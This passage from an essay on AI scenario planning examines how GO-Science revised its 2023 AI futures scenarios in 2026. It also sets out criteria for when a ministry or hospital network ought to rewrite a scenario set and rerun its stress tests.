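GO-Science merged the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth. It kept the method and most of the critical uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence and narratives. The new scores come from the 2026 scenario narratives, and half of the twenty are the same as in 2023. The list of changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

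These scores are easy to misread because the scale changed between 2023 and 2026. Open Frontier (2026) has a lower capability score than AI Wild West (2023), even though its AI can run cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks and the earlier scenario's systems were "moderately capable". Even the lowest score in 2026 means AI well above the systems of that year. A department that compared only the numbers could wrongly conclude that GO-Science now expected less of AI.

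The reasons for the changes also differ. GO-Science replaced AI Disappoints partly because it had come to think AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. Events had made the low end of the old range harder to defend. By contrast, it raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because widespread job losses would require many firms to adopt AI. This was equally true in 2023, so a stricter consistency check could have caught the problem then. It added Augmented Growth for balance. Only the first of these changes came mainly from events, so the number of changes is a poor measure of how badly the old scenarios had aged.

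A match with events also does not show that the old set predicted them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than Western ones, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models. This fits the scenario AI Wild West, in which many actors, including authoritarian states, run their own AI. But the set also included AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which a few technology companies controlled the best systems, so at least one scenario was likely to match events.

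It is more useful to ask whether anything important happened that fitted none of the scenarios, and whether any scenario had become impossible. The best evidence would come from decisions people made using the set, for example if a department changed a policy after a stress test and later avoided a loss. GO-Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find them helpful, but not whether their policies improved.

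### When to rewrite a set

The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. That suits a forecast, but a ministry would struggle with scenarios that changed so often, because it couldn't compare one department's stress test with another's. It could check its signposts every quarter, review the set once a year, and rewrite it only if at least one of these things has happened:

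- An important development fits none of the scenarios, even in part.
- Events have settled one of the critical uncertainties, or have made a supposedly fixed condition uncertain.
- A reason for excluding a combination has turned out to be wrong. For example, if governments gave AI top priority even without automated AI research, the US–China race that CFG excluded would belong in its set.
- The end date is too close for the decisions that the set is meant to inform.

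The last of these matters for the GO-Science set, which still ends in 2030. The 2023 scenarios covered about seven years, but the 2026 ones cover only four. They are still useful for a contract that runs until 2029, but by 2028 they will be of little use to a hospital starting a three-year training course.

A set of scenarios doesn't need rewriting just because one of them becomes more likely. If suppliers begin to merge, the hospital network should reconsider its plan, but it doesn't need to delete the Open Tools scenario. Deleting unlikely scenarios one by one would leave it with a single forecast and no way to notice if the trend reversed.

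Slow publication can also make a set out of date before most people see it. The Government Office for Science finished its earlier report in January 2024 but published it in April 2025, after DeepSeek's release. It had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated. Writers can help by printing the date of their evidence on the cover and adding a page of recent developments when publication is late.

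When writers revise a set, they should keep the old version and give a reason for every change. GO-Science gave reasons for several of its changes, but its list doesn't explain why capability fell from 4 to 3 in Transformation Economy or why adoption fell from 5 to 4 in Take-Off. Without a reason, users can't tell whether the world has changed or the writers have corrected a mistake.

Users then need to repeat their stress tests, starting with the decisions they can still change. Suppose the regulator refuses to allow unsigned scan reports in 2028, after the hospital network has installed its multi-supplier system. Automated Wards becomes less likely, and the single-supplier contract looks attractive again. But the network can't use the old scores, because it would now have to pay to replace the system it installed. If that expense lowers the contract's scores by two points, they fall from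 10, 7 and 8 in the first three scenarios to 8, 5 and 6. The multi-supplier system scores 8, 6 and 7, so the network should keep it even if the board rules out Automated Wards completely.
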